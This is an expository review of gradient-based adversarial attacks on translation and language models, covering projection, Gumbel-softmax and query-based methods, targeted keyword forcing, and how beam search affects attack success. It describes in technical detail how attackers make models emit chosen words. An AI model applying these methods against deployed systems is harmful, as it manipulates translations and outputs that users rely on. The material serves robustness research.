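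Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) ran the most detailed test of the ranking in *ADAPT*, while looking for texts that strongly activate one chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They drew 64 replacements from the 1,024 with the best estimates and recorded which ones helped. Replacements near the bottom of this list helped almost as often as those near the top, but the largest improvements came mostly from the top.

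They also drew replacements from the model's predictions of likely words, without using the gradient. Many of the replacements that helped had mediocre or very bad gradient estimates. Those with very bad estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, whose value the gradient estimate seems to miss systematically. A search that tests only the replacements with the best estimates never finds them.

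These results may not carry over fully to translation. An internal feature may respond to a single word, in which case almost every replacement leaves it unchanged and the gradient gives little guidance. But an attacker who wants one particular word in the output may have a similar problem, so I expect the ranking to be noisy in translation too.

### Moving among the embeddings and projecting back

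An attacker can also let the embeddings take any value during the search and convert them to real words afterwards. Cheng and colleagues tried the simplest version of this on 100 news texts for summarisation. They ran gradient descent to the end and only then replaced each embedding with that of the nearest word. The attack failed on every text.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with the original word at 0, another word at 10 and no words in between. If the attack loss is lowest at 4, gradient descent stops there, and rounding to the nearest word restores the original sentence. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the vocabulary fills so little of that space that even the word nearest to the stopping point can be far away.

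Seq2Sick, the attack that Cheng and colleagues built instead, rounds after every step. This rounding is called projection, and it means that each new gradient describes a sentence made of real words. The program minimises

L(X + δ) + λ₁ Σ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σ min ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖,

where L is the attack loss, xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word, δᵢ is the change to it, and the minimum runs over the embeddings w of all words in the vocabulary. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties, and both were 1 in the keyword attacks.

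The first penalty, the group lasso, keeps the number of changed words small by penalising the length of each change. At each step, the program shortens every change by a fixed amount and sets any change shorter than that to zero. If the fixed amount is 0.5, changes of length 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 become 0, 0 and 1.5, so only one word is still different. The more common penalty, the square of each change, almost vanishes for small changes, so it would leave nearly every word slightly different, and each might turn into another word after rounding.

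The second penalty is the distance from each moved embedding to the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues added it because the search often moved embeddings into regions with few or no words, where projecting an embedding onto even the nearest word changes it a lot.

Each step takes only one backward pass. The projection is the slow part because it searches the vocabulary for the nearest word at every position.

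### An attack that keeps choosing the easiest position

Projecting after every step can keep the search stuck on the same word. In the toy case, a step from 0 to 3 rounds back to 0, and so does the next one. The search can leave a word only if a single step takes it more than halfway to another.

The keyword attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues avoids this by keeping a list of the sentences it has already produced. It works as follows:

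1. Run the translation model and find the output position where the keyword's logit is closest to the highest logit.
2. Compute the gradient of the keyword's log-loss at that position, plus a penalty for moving away from the original sentence.
3. Move all the input embeddings a small step against this gradient.
4. Find the nearest real token for each embedding.
5. If the resulting sentence is new, continue from it. If it is already on the list, continue from the unrounded embeddings, so that small steps can add up.
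6. Stop if the translation of the rounded sentence contains the keyword. Otherwise go back to the start, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The choice of position matters because every edit changes all the logits. Suppose the keyword's logit trails the highest logit by 6.0, 2.5 and 4.1 at three positions. The program targets the second, where the gap is smallest. After one edit, the gaps might be 5.0, 3.2 and 1.9, so it switches to the third. If the attacker had fixed the second position in advance, the same edit would have set the attack back by widening the gap there from 2.5 to 3.2.

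The attack also measures the distance between words differently. Seq2Sick uses the translation model's embeddings, which don't always place words with similar meanings close together. Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained a conversion from those embeddings to the embeddings of a language model, which they expected to reflect meaning better. They use the converted embeddings for both the projection and the penalty.

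The tests of the attack used Marian models, a family of freely available translation models, and 1,000 English sentences for each language. The keyword was "war" ("guerre" in French and "Krieg" in German).

| | French: success | French: similarity | German: success | German: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadrizadeh and colleagues | 99.29% | 0.83 | 83.84% | 0.77 |
| Seq2Sick | 86.68% | 0.73 | 27.41% | 0.74 |

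The similarity figures (1 means no difference in meaning) cover only successful attacks, so Seq2Sick's figure for German comes from about a quarter of the sentences. These were probably the easier ones, so the real difference in similarity may be larger than in the table. The new attack was also faster, taking 8.2 seconds to force "guerre" compared with 38.4 for Seq2Sick.

In one published example, the attacker wanted "programme" in the French translation of a sentence about a rescue package. Seq2Sick replaced "package" with "Programs", which barely counts as an attack because "programmes" is then a correct translation. The attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues left "package" alone and changed the last word of the sentence, "bureaucracy", to a cut-off form of "workforce". This changed the French for "package", many words earlier, from "plan" to "programme". Few people would think of that edit,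 but the gradient covers every input position, however far it is from the word that has to change.

The success rate fell sharply without the free choice of output position, but this choice can't explain the lead over Seq2Sick, because Seq2Sick's keyword loss also allows it. The lead must come from other differences, such as the language-model embeddings, the list of earlier sentences, or the repeat attempts with a weaker similarity penalty. The results don't show which of these mattered most.

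*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) describes a related way to optimise prompts for other models. The program keeps the unrounded embeddings throughout. At each step, it rounds a copy of them to real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the unrounded embeddings. This lets small updates accumulate while every gradient is computed on real text.

### Giving every replacement a probability

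The remaining approach replaces each token with a mixture of tokens. For every position, the program stores a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A sentence of 12 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 needs 360,000 scores. Because the scores can vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust them all at once.

To run the model on such a mixture, the program takes a weighted average of the embeddings. If a position is 70% "helps" and 30% "stops", the model receives 0.7 times the embedding of "helps" plus 0.3 times that of "stops". But a real sentence has a single word at each position, and the mixture may produce exactly the translation the attacker wants even when neither "helps" nor "stops" does.

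The Gumbel-softmax reduces this problem by making the mixtures look more like single words. It adds a random number gⱼ, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to each score θⱼ, and then computes

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The random numbers have a convenient property. If the program simply took the token with the highest total, it would pick each token exactly as often as the softmax probabilities require. Picking the highest has no useful gradient, however, so the formula uses a softmax as a smooth substitute.

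The temperature T controls how smooth the mixture is. Suppose only two tokens matter and their totals are 2.0 and 1.0. At T = 1 the mixture is 73% to 27%. At T = 0.1 it is 99.995% to 0.005%, which is nearly a single word, but a small rise in the first score changes the mixture about 400 times less than at T = 1, so the gradient is close to zero. A high temperature gives a useful gradient, but for an unrealistic input that blends the two words.

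Guo and colleagues introduced this method for attacks on text classifiers. It lowered the accuracy of the news classifier mentioned earlier to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for the attack without gradients. The attacker can add any goal that has a gradient, and Guo and colleagues added one for fluent text and one for similarity to the original. After the optimisation, the program draws real sentences from the probabilities. Some of these sentences fail even when the loss for the mixtures is low, so the program keeps drawing until one works or it reaches a limit.

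*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) uses the method for untargeted attacks on translation. The program gives each original token a higher starting score, so the search begins near the original sentence. It adjusts the scores for 100 rounds to raise the log-loss of the correct translation. Then it draws 100 sentences, translates them and keeps the one with the worst translation.

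On the Marian models, this attack cut the BLEU score by more than half for 71.79% of sentences in French and 72.55% in German. A version of Seq2Sick adapted to the same goal did so for 28.11% and 37.34%. Some of the difference may come from having 100 sentences to choose from. Drawing and translating them took 4.75 seconds, compared with 2.91 seconds for the optimisation.

TWGA, the English–Chinese attack by Wu and colleagues, applies the same idea to a chosen word. Although its full name is Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack, it is a removal attack, because it makes the correct translation of a source word disappear. The attacker picks an English word and looks up all its Chinese translations in a dictionary. The program may change any word in the sentence except that one.

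At every step of the translation, TWGA applies a hinge loss that pushes the logits of the listed Chinese words below the highest logit of any other word. It adds up these losses over the whole output because the unwanted word could appear anywhere. Two language models, one running from left to right and the other from right to left, add penalties for unnatural English.

The program adds random numbers to the scores and picks the most likely token at each position. A new token must match the old one in capitalisation and in whether it is a piece of a longer word. The program then translates the sentence and checks whether the translation still contains any of the listed words. If it does, the program tries again with new random numbers, up to 100 times.

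### What each method gets wrong

All these methods compute a gradient for one thing and then use it for another.

| Method | What the gradient describes | Where the error comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking edits | Tiny changes to the current sentence | The attacker makes a whole replacement |
| Projection | Small steps among the embeddings | The nearest word is somewhere else |
| Gumbel-softmax | Mixtures of words | The final sentence needs one word per position |

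Ranking keeps the search within real text, but it evaluates only one replacement at a time. If two words have to change together and neither change helps alone, a greedy search is unlikely to find the pair. Cheng and colleagues criticise greedy methods because the number of options grows quickly with sentence length, and they designed Seq2Sick to search all positions at once. The Gumbel-softmax also searches all positions together.

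Projection has a different weakness because it picks the nearest word without measuring its effect on the attack loss. It can therefore pass over a slightly more distant word that would have worked.

The experiments don't agree on which method is best. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-2, an older language model, write a chosen text, such as a senator's name. Their ranking method with averaged gradients found more such prompts than either a ranking method with a single gradient or the Gumbel-softmax attack by Guo and colleagues. In translation, Wu and colleagues found the opposite order, with TWGA ahead of both Seq2Sick and the ranking attack by Wallace and colleagues. Each group's own method did best in its experiments. The goals also differed, since a removal attack can succeed with any replacement word, while a prompt for a senator's name has to produce exactly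 that name.

Each of these attacks ends by running the real model on real text, whether on 50 candidates per position, on each projected sentence, or on up to 100 random draws. An error in the gradient can therefore lead the attacker to make extra attempts or miss an edit that would have worked, but it can't make a failed attack look like a success.

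## Why does a targeted attack need more accurate gradients?

There is a good argument that gradient errors hinder a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular word, more than an untargeted attack, which can succeed with any mistake. The evidence mostly fits it, although nobody seems to have tested it directly.

The usual measure of the error in an estimated gradient is c, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and exact gradients. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

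### What a wrong direction costs

Over a small step the attack loss behaves like a straight line. A step of length s in the best direction lowers it by s‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the exact gradient. If the step goes off at an angle, only the part of it that lies along the best direction counts, and the loss falls by

c · s‖g‖.

The attacker therefore makes only a fraction c of the progress. Reaching a fixed goal takes a step twice as long at c = 0.5 and ten times as long at c = 0.1.

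This fraction is the same for both kinds of attacker, but the targeted attacker usually has further to go. In the invented greeting example, "fine" was 0.4 behind "good" and "attack" was 7.0 behind. Suppose that each unit of movement in the best direction closes either gap by 1, and that the attacker can move at most 10 units before the change becomes too obvious. With exact gradients, the attacker needs 0.4 units to get "fine" and 7 to get "attack". At c = 0.5 these distances double to 0.8 and 14 units, so the attacker can still get "fine" but not "attack". Staying within the 10-unit limit requires a c of at least 0.04 for "fine" and at least 0.7 for "attack".

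### The luck of the untargeted attacker

The untargeted attacker has a second advantage, because a step in a poor direction may still make some other wrong word more likely. If the attacker aims for "fine" and gets "warm" instead, the translation is still wrong.

An idealised model gives a rough estimate of this effect's size. It uses a space of d = 512 dimensions, the size of one word's embedding in the models that Wu and colleagues attacked. Suppose K = 1,000 rival words could replace the original, each with its own best direction, independent of the others. The attacker knows nothing and steps in a random direction.

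For any one rival, the cosine between the random step and the best direction is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. The squares of a direction's cosines with 512 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average square is 1/512 and a typical cosine is 1/√512, or about 0.044, in size. The cosines follow a bell curve with roughly that standard deviation.

The untargeted attacker needs only the luckiest of the 1,000 rivals. The chance that a given rival's cosine exceeds m times the typical size is roughly exp(−m²/2), so about K · exp(−m²/2) rivals do better than that. This number falls to 1 when m = √(2 ln K), which puts the luckiest rival's cosine at about

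√(2 ln K) / √d = √(2 ln K / d) = √(13.8 / 512) ≈ 0.16.

By this formula, a random step gives the luckiest rival about 16% of the progress of an exact step. The figure is closer to 14%, because the largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.2 standard deviations, not 3.7. A rival chosen in advance makes no progress on average. To match the luckiest rival's progress, a targeted attacker would have to try about 1,000 random steps and keep the best one.

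In this model, an untargeted attacker makes some progress by luck even with a poor gradient. If the estimated gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the direction the attacker wanted, some other rival word will still get around 16%. The targeted attacker gets only 5%, because gains by other words don't help. The difference disappears once the gradient is good, because at c = 0.5 the word the attacker aimed at is almost certainly the one that gains most.

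This is only an illustration. Real rivals aren't independent, since an edit that raises "fine" probably raises "nice" too. This has a modest effect because K enters through a logarithm, and even 50 independent rivals would give 12%. The number of dimensions matters more. If the attacker moves all the words of a 12-word sentence at once, d is 6,144 and the luckiest of 1,000 rivals gets only 5%. The luckiest rival may also start so far behind that the progress is useless. Finally, the straight-line rule is only approximate for a jump as large as swapping one real word for another.

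### Random edits against gradients, for three goals

If the argument is right, random edits should work nearly as well as gradient-guided ones when the attacker wants any damage at all, but much worse when the attacker wants to force a chosen word. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two on their character-level models, which translate French, German and Czech into English.

In the untargeted test, both attackers made one edit in every word. One used the gradient to choose the edit and the other chose at random. Neither was allowed to turn a word into another word in the model's vocabulary, because a different translation might then be correct. For example, changing one letter of "Nacht" (German for "night") gives "nackt", which means "nude". The table gives the BLEU score after each attack, where lower scores mean more damage.

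| Edit | French: gradient / random | German: gradient / random | Czech: gradient / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a character | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insert a character | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Delete a character | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap two neighbours | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

Without an attack, the same models score about 38, 32 and 26. Random edits remove most of that score, and using gradients lowers it only a little further. The advantage of gradients is largest for flips, where there are many new characters to choose from. For swaps in German and Czech, random edits did slightly more damage than gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that breaking such a brittle system is a poor way to compare attackers, and they recommend attacks with a specific goal instead.

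The first specific goal was to remove a chosen word from the translation. Both attackers, one with gradients and one without, could now change up to 20% of the characters, one edit at a time. For French, gradients cut the edits from 7.7 characters to 1.9 and the queries from 8.9 thousand to 2.3 thousand. The query counts appear to be totals for the whole test set of about 1,100 sentences, which would mean roughly two queries per sentence with gradients and eight without.

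Their success rate also takes account of damage to the rest of the translation. If T is the original translation, T_adv the translation after the attack, and T_p the ideal result, in which only the chosen word has changed, the attack succeeds if

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the researchers set. In the running example, changing one word of the German left a BLEU score of 78, so that is the score of the ideal. An attack that also garbles half the sentence might score 39. Its ratio is then 0.5, which passes at α = 0.5 and fails at α = 0.7. As printed, the formula doesn't check that the chosen word has gone, and an attack that changed nothing would pass easily. Presumably they applied it only where the word had in fact disappeared.

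In one of their published examples, removing a swear word gave a ratio of 0.52, so much of the sentence changed with it. On this measure too, the attacker with gradients removed words far more successfully than the random one.

The last goal was to replace the chosen word with the word the model ranked second. Both attackers did much worse at this than at removal, but the one with gradients still did clearly better. In one successful example, "feminist" became "ruin" and nothing else in the translation changed, for a ratio of 1.00. Forcing the 100th most likely word was messier. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the attack had to scramble the German word beyond recognition, and the ratio fell to 0.70.

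The pattern across the three goals fits the argument, but the test conditions changed along with the goals. The untargeted attacks put a typo in every word, which may damage a sentence so badly that choosing better typos can't make it much worse. With only one or two edits per sentence, gradients might have had a clear advantage there too. The gradient attack also searched more thoroughly with each goal, making all its edits at once in the untargeted test, one by one for removal, and with a beam search for replacement.

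### Ranking positions is not enough

The contrast was even sharper in the word-level tests by Wu and colleagues, where random replacement removed a chosen word in 53.89% of sentences but never forced a new one in. However, many of the successes in these tests were invalid, both with and without gradients.

How well an attack forces a chosen word into the translation depends on how much it uses the gradient. One attack, a version of an older method called TextFooler, uses the gradient only to decide which positions to attack, not which words to put there. It forced the chosen word in only 0.85% of sentences, against 59.17% for Seq2Sick, which uses the gradient of that word's own loss to choose the replacement words.

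The same position-ranking method reached 84.64% when the goal was to remove a word. Knowing where the model is sensitive seems to be enough for removal, since almost any change in the right place will work. To make a particular word appear in the translation, the attacker also has to know which change to make.

The two attacks also differ in how freely they can change words. TextFooler was built to make limited word substitutions, while Seq2Sick can replace any word with any other in the vocabulary. Some of the gap between 0.85% and 59.17% must come from that difference.

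The 53.89% figure also makes removal look easier than it is. Under stricter rules that protect the source word, random replacement removed its translation in only 10.60% of cases on the same type of model. Seq2Sick, with its loss reversed, reached 47.19%, and Wu and colleagues' gradient attack reached 72.91%. So gradients also help a lot with removal when the attacker can't delete the word from the source.

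### Estimating a gradient from queries

Random edits use no gradient at all, so none of this shows how accurate the gradient has to be. Attacks on image classifiers are better evidence, because many of them have to work with rough estimates of the gradient.

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier may still be able to read its scores. To find out how the loss f depends on one pixel value, the attacker raises that value by a small amount δ, queries the model again and computes

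(f(x + δe) − f(x)) / δ,

where e stands for a change to that pixel value alone. Doing this for every pixel value gives the whole gradient, but it is expensive. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, count 268,204 queries for one gradient of a standard classifier. If the attacker nudges each value both up and down, which is more precise, the number is 536,406, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018).

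An attacker can use fewer queries by nudging all the pixels at once in a random direction u, measuring the change in the same way, multiplying it by u, and averaging the results over several directions. With k directions in a space of d dimensions, the estimate has a cosine of about √(k/d) with the exact gradient, as long as k is much smaller than d. (On average, k random perpendicular directions capture k/d of the squared length of any vector.) For the classifier above, a cosine of 0.16 takes about 7,000 queries and a cosine of 0.5 about 67,000. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries.

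The attacker can do better with some prior knowledge of the gradients. Ilyas and colleagues found that gradients at successive steps of an attack are very similar, with a cosine of about 0.9, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. They used both facts to reduce an untargeted attack's failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% and its average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117.

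An attacker can't estimate gradients for text by changing a word by a small δ, because words are discrete. With only query access, the attacker has to try replacing whole words, and *TransFool* (2023) reports that even an untargeted attack of this kind on translation models takes more than a thousand queries. If the system returns only finished translations, an untargeted attacker can still use the drop in BLEU score to measure progress, but a targeted attacker has no such guide.

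### The same attacks with and without a chosen target

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, ran several query-based attacks in both targeted and untargeted forms. The targeted attacker had to make the classifier choose the next category on the list. These are the results for one network on a set of small photographs.

| Attack | Untargeted: queries | Untargeted: success | Targeted: queries | Targeted: success |
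|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 25,344 | 100% | 88,966 | 60% |
| AutoZoom | 9,770 | 100% | 52,174 | 95% |
| Opt-attack | 60,437 | 100% | 214,015 | 78% |
| Du and colleagues | 3,268 | 99% | 12,897 | 54% |

Targeted attacks took 3.5 to 5.3 times as many queries, added about twice as much noise to the picture, and still succeeded less often. The increase in queries varies a lot between tasks. For ZOO, which estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, it was only 8% on handwritten digits but eightfold on a different set of photographs, although both tasks have ten categories.

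Du and colleagues also measured how accurate the estimated gradients were, which is rare. For ZOO, the average cosine with the exact gradient was 0.395 in untargeted attacks and 0.363 in targeted ones. Although the accuracy was nearly the same, untargeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time and targeted attacks 60%, so a cosine just below 0.4 was often not good enough to force a chosen answer.

In the same measurements, the attack by Du and colleagues fits this pattern less well. It predicts most gradients instead of estimating them, using a small network trained on the gradients of other classifiers and corrected with occasional queries. In targeted attacks, its predictions had a cosine of only 0.225, well below ZOO's 0.363, yet it succeeded almost as often (54% against 60%) with a seventh of the queries. This suggests that accuracy isn't the only factor, although the attack did add more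 noise, as one would expect from a less direct route, and the two methods differ in too many other ways for this to settle much.

The predictions were better in untargeted attacks, with a cosine of 0.356. One likely reason is that the network was trained on gradients of an untargeted loss. The direction that makes a picture look less like a cat may be similar across classifiers and attacks, while the direction towards a particular wrong answer depends on which answer the attacker wants.

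Two other comparisons of query-based attacks support this. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack that estimates gradients from queries almost never hit a chosen target when it had few queries. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), Zheng, Yan and colleagues found across many methods that attacking a picture takes more queries if the picture is far from the boundary where the classifier changes its answer. A chosen answer is usually further away than the nearest wrong one, which suggests that forcing it takes more queries.

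### How bad a gradient can an untargeted attacker use?

Ilyas and colleagues tested an attacker that takes a single step in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. They gave the attacker the correct sign for a random 20% of the entries and random signs for the rest. On average the random signs cancel out, so by the straight-line rule the step makes a fifth of the progress of a step with every sign correct. It still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 photographs.

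It helps to know the signs of the largest gradient entries. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), an attacker with the correct signs for the largest 30% of entries caused about 70% of the pictures in each of three image collections to be misclassified. Both experiments were untargeted. Ilyas and colleagues expect their methods to extend easily to chosen targets, but they didn't test how many correct signs that would take.

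However, an untargeted attack can also fail if its gradient estimates are too inaccurate. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, defended a classifier by adding a little random noise to every input it received. The attacker estimates the gradient from a small difference between two of the classifier's answers, and the noise can obscure that difference. The defended classifier lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the failure rate of the improved attack by Ilyas and colleagues rose from 2% to 53.6%. Attackers can send the same input several times and average the answers. In another test, averaging ten answers instead of using one reduced the failure rate of a simpler attack from 48.4% to 34.2%, but successful attacks took four times as many queries.

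Rounding is a different sort of error, and it should hurt the untargeted attacker more. When an attack uses log-loss, the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the word or label in the loss. The untargeted attacker uses the log-loss of the answer the model is already sure of. In the running example, that answer is "hilft", with a probability of 98.2%, so the factor is 0.018. The targeted attacker uses the log-loss of "verhaftet", whose probability is 1.8%, so the factor is 0.982, or 55 times as large. If "hilft" led by 16 instead of 4, the untargeted factor would be about one ten-millionth, and much of the gradient could be lost to rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

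*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accurate gradients can matter. The paper's method rescales the logits before computing the loss so that the gradient stays large enough. One defended image classifier kept 79.12% accuracy under an attack with plain log-loss, which made the defence look excellent, but only 40.12% under the rescaled loss. A loss that compares logits directly, like the one in Seq2Sick, gave a similar 40.07%. That classifier was an extreme case, and for the others rescaling lowered accuracy by less than four points.

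The kind of gradient error matters as well as its size. A gradient that has shrunk to zero stops any attack that relies on it. If the gradient keeps its full size but points partly in the wrong direction, an untargeted attack may still succeed, because any wrong translation counts.

### What nobody has measured

The comparisons in translation are between gradients and chance. They show that a gradient helps an attacker more when the attacker has a chosen word in mind, but they don't show that the gradient has to be more accurate. A rough gradient might have done nearly as well as an exact one in all three of Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests.

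The researchers write that "correct gradients are more of an important issue for targeted attacks" because the attacker wants more than to break the system. The error they mean arises when the attacker computes gradients for one decoder and the victim uses another. They therefore matched the decoders wherever they compared the three attack goals, and accepted a mismatch only in later tests, which were all untargeted. But they never ran a targeted attack both with and without the mismatch, so they can't say how much it would have weakened the attack.

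The closest thing to a direct test comes from language models. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* that extra steps clearly raised an attack's success with exact gradients but hardly did with predicted ones. However, predicted gradients worked about as well as exact ones when the attack checked its candidates against the true loss.

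That last point suggests that the search methods used on text may tolerate much error in the gradient. An attack that tries 50 candidates at each position needs the right word to be among the 50, but not ranked first, and a gradient with a cosine of 0.3 might well be accurate enough for that.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could compute the exact gradient for a translation model, add random noise until the cosine similarity between the noisy and exact gradients is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and run untargeted, removal and targeted attacks on the same sentences with the same number of edits. If the argument is right, the targeted attack should start to fail at a cosine similarity where the untargeted one still works.

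## How does the decoding method affect an attack?

A translation model scores each word given the prefix, the words already written in the translation. If the victim's decoder writes a different prefix from the one the attacker assumed, the attacker's gradient is based on scores that the victim never computes. Ebrahimi and colleagues were referring to this error when they wrote that correct gradients matter more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

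### Why a gradient is exact for only one prefix

The logits change smoothly as the source embeddings change, but the word that greedy decoding chooses changes in jumps. In the running example, "hilft" has a logit of 9 and "verhaftet" has 5. If small changes to the source raise "verhaftet" to 6, 7 or 8.9, the model still writes "hilft", but at 9.1 it writes "verhaftet". The choice therefore has a rate of change of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the rate is undefined.

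A backward pass can't send a gradient through the decoder's choice of a word. It treats the words already generated as fixed and computes only how the source directly affects the next logits. This is correct for a tiny change to the source embeddings, which almost never alters those earlier words, but replacing a whole source word often alters them.

Suppose the attacker wants to force a word into the fifth position and uses the gradient to choose a replacement for an English word near the start. If the replacement also makes the model begin with "Der Polizist" instead of "Polizist", every later word moves one place to the right, and the model scores the fifth position after a different prefix. The gradient's first-order estimate doesn't include these changes.

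Changing words in the target prefix can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, even when the source sentence stays the same. In *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, Zeng and Xiong (2021) replaced some prefix words with similar ones, and the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 71.2% to 61.3% for English–Chinese and from 78.8% to 64.0% for Chinese–English. Replacements near the start of the prefix did more damage than those near the end, since an early word is part of every later prefix.

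A transformer's attention weights control how much it draws on each source word when it scores an output word. Zeng and Xiong then attacked the source by using the weights for the first output word to choose which source words to replace. This cut the English–Chinese BLEU score to 17.4, compared with 19.2 when they chose the positions at random.

Choosing the positions with the largest gradients gave a BLEU score of 22.2, which was worse than choosing positions at random. Zeng and Xiong suspect that the size of a gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. Another possible reason is that the gradient leaves out the damage a wrong first word does to the words after it, though they didn't test this.

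These attacks were all untargeted. An attacker who wants to force one word without changing the rest of the translation may do better to avoid the front, because a change there is more likely to affect the other words.

### Greedy gradients against a beam of four

Greedy decoding keeps only one prefix at each step, so the attacker knows which prefix to use for the gradient. A beam search of width four keeps four prefixes, and any of them may become the translation. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, an attacker can get correct gradients either by using greedy decoding or by building beam search into the model itself, which takes more computation.

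They used greedy decoding for the attacker. The victim also used greedy decoding when they compared the three attack goals, but it used beam search with a beam size of four in their later, untargeted tests of training methods that make a model more robust.

The mismatched gradients were still useful. The table gives BLEU scores for models without special training, all decoded with a beam size of four. The random attacker used the same four kinds of edit as the gradient attacker, in the same proportions.

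| Source language | No attack | Random edits | Edits chosen with greedy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| German | 31.8 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Czech | 26.4 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

When the attacker and the translation system both used greedy decoding, the gradient attacks left translation scores of 3.9 to 6.3, depending on the language and the kind of edit. The decoding mismatch therefore can't have weakened the untargeted attacks much. But random typos did nearly as well, so this is an easy test, and the mismatch might have weakened a targeted attack far more.

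### A word that greedy decoding writes and beam search drops

Suppose an attacker has just managed to make a chosen word the most likely first word of the translation. The numbers are invented, and each continuation is the most likely one after its first word.

| First word | Probability | Probability of the continuation | Whole translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.153 |
| Rival | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.441 |

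Greedy decoding produces the target translation, so the attack succeeds. Beam search with a beam of two keeps both the target's first word and its rival, extends each, and returns the higher-scoring translation, which begins with the rival, so the attack fails. An attacker who tested only with greedy decoding would count this input as a success.

To win under beam search, the target's probability p has to satisfy

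p × 0.3 > (1 − p) × 0.9,

which means that p must exceed 0.75. In logits, the target's lead over the rival has to grow from 0.04 to ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. The forced word needs a lead large enough to make up for its poorer continuation.

Forced words probably have poorer continuations in many cases, because the attacker changes only a word or two of the English, and the rest of the source, such as the clause about keeping the assembly in order, still fits the old translation.

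Beam search is less of a problem for an untargeted attack than for a targeted one. If it drops one wrong word, it may still return another wrong translation, although it may also restore the right one.

Beam search can also help a targeted attacker. If the target word has a probability of 0.45 and another word has 0.55, greedy decoding chooses the other word. But if the target word's best continuation has a probability of 0.8 and the other word's has 0.4, beam search chooses the target word, because its sequence has a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the other. This is more likely when the target is a fluent sentence than when it is a random keyword.

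### Direct tests on translation

*TransFool* directly tests the effect of beam size, but only for an untargeted attack. The attack counted as a success if it cut the translation's BLEU score by more than half. Against the Marian English–French model, it succeeded in 69.3% of cases with greedy decoding, 70.4% with a beam of two, 68.7% with three, 69.5% with four and 68.1% with six. With about 1,000 sentences, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The altered sentences were also equally similar to the originals at every beam size.

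According to the paper, beam size didn't matter because the attack uses the model's training loss, which doesn't involve a beam. Another possible reason is that the program checks the victim's real translation as it goes and continues until that translation is bad enough, so it can adapt to whatever decoder the victim uses. The test doesn't show what happens to a finished input when the victim switches decoders.

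Beam search seems to help against changes that aren't tailored to it. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) inserted a single token into sentences that a model had translated well. Sometimes the new translation had almost nothing to do with the source. This happened less often with beam search than with greedy decoding.

No comparable test of a targeted attack on translation seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from summarisation, where Cheng and colleagues used a beam of five and still forced a single keyword into almost every headline. This suggests that beam search alone offers little defence, at least when the attack only needs one keyword to appear anywhere in the output. But without a run using greedy decoding for comparison, the result doesn't show whether beam search made the attack harder.

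### Leaving a margin

The simplest protection against a change of decoder is to make the chosen word lead by more than it needs to. The safety margin ε in Cheng and colleagues' losses does this, because the search keeps working on a keyword until that keyword leads by ε. In the example above, an ε of 1.1 or slightly more would have been enough, as long as the extra edits didn't make the continuation worse.

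Cheng and colleagues write that a larger ε generally gives a more confident output and a higher success rate, but takes more iterations. It may also take more changes to the source, which makes the attack easier to notice.

Carlini and Wagner found the same trade-off with speech. The loss that gave them quieter noise has no margin. When they decoded the recordings with beam search, the transcription was often closer to the target phrase than to the original, but didn't match it exactly. That fails as a targeted attack, which needs every letter right, though it would have succeeded as an untargeted one.

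Published results may come from attacks on a weaker decoder than people normally use. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) notes that DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, typically uses a beam of 500 and that considering so many candidates makes it more robust. The paper nevertheless sets the recogniser to greedy decoding for its attack.

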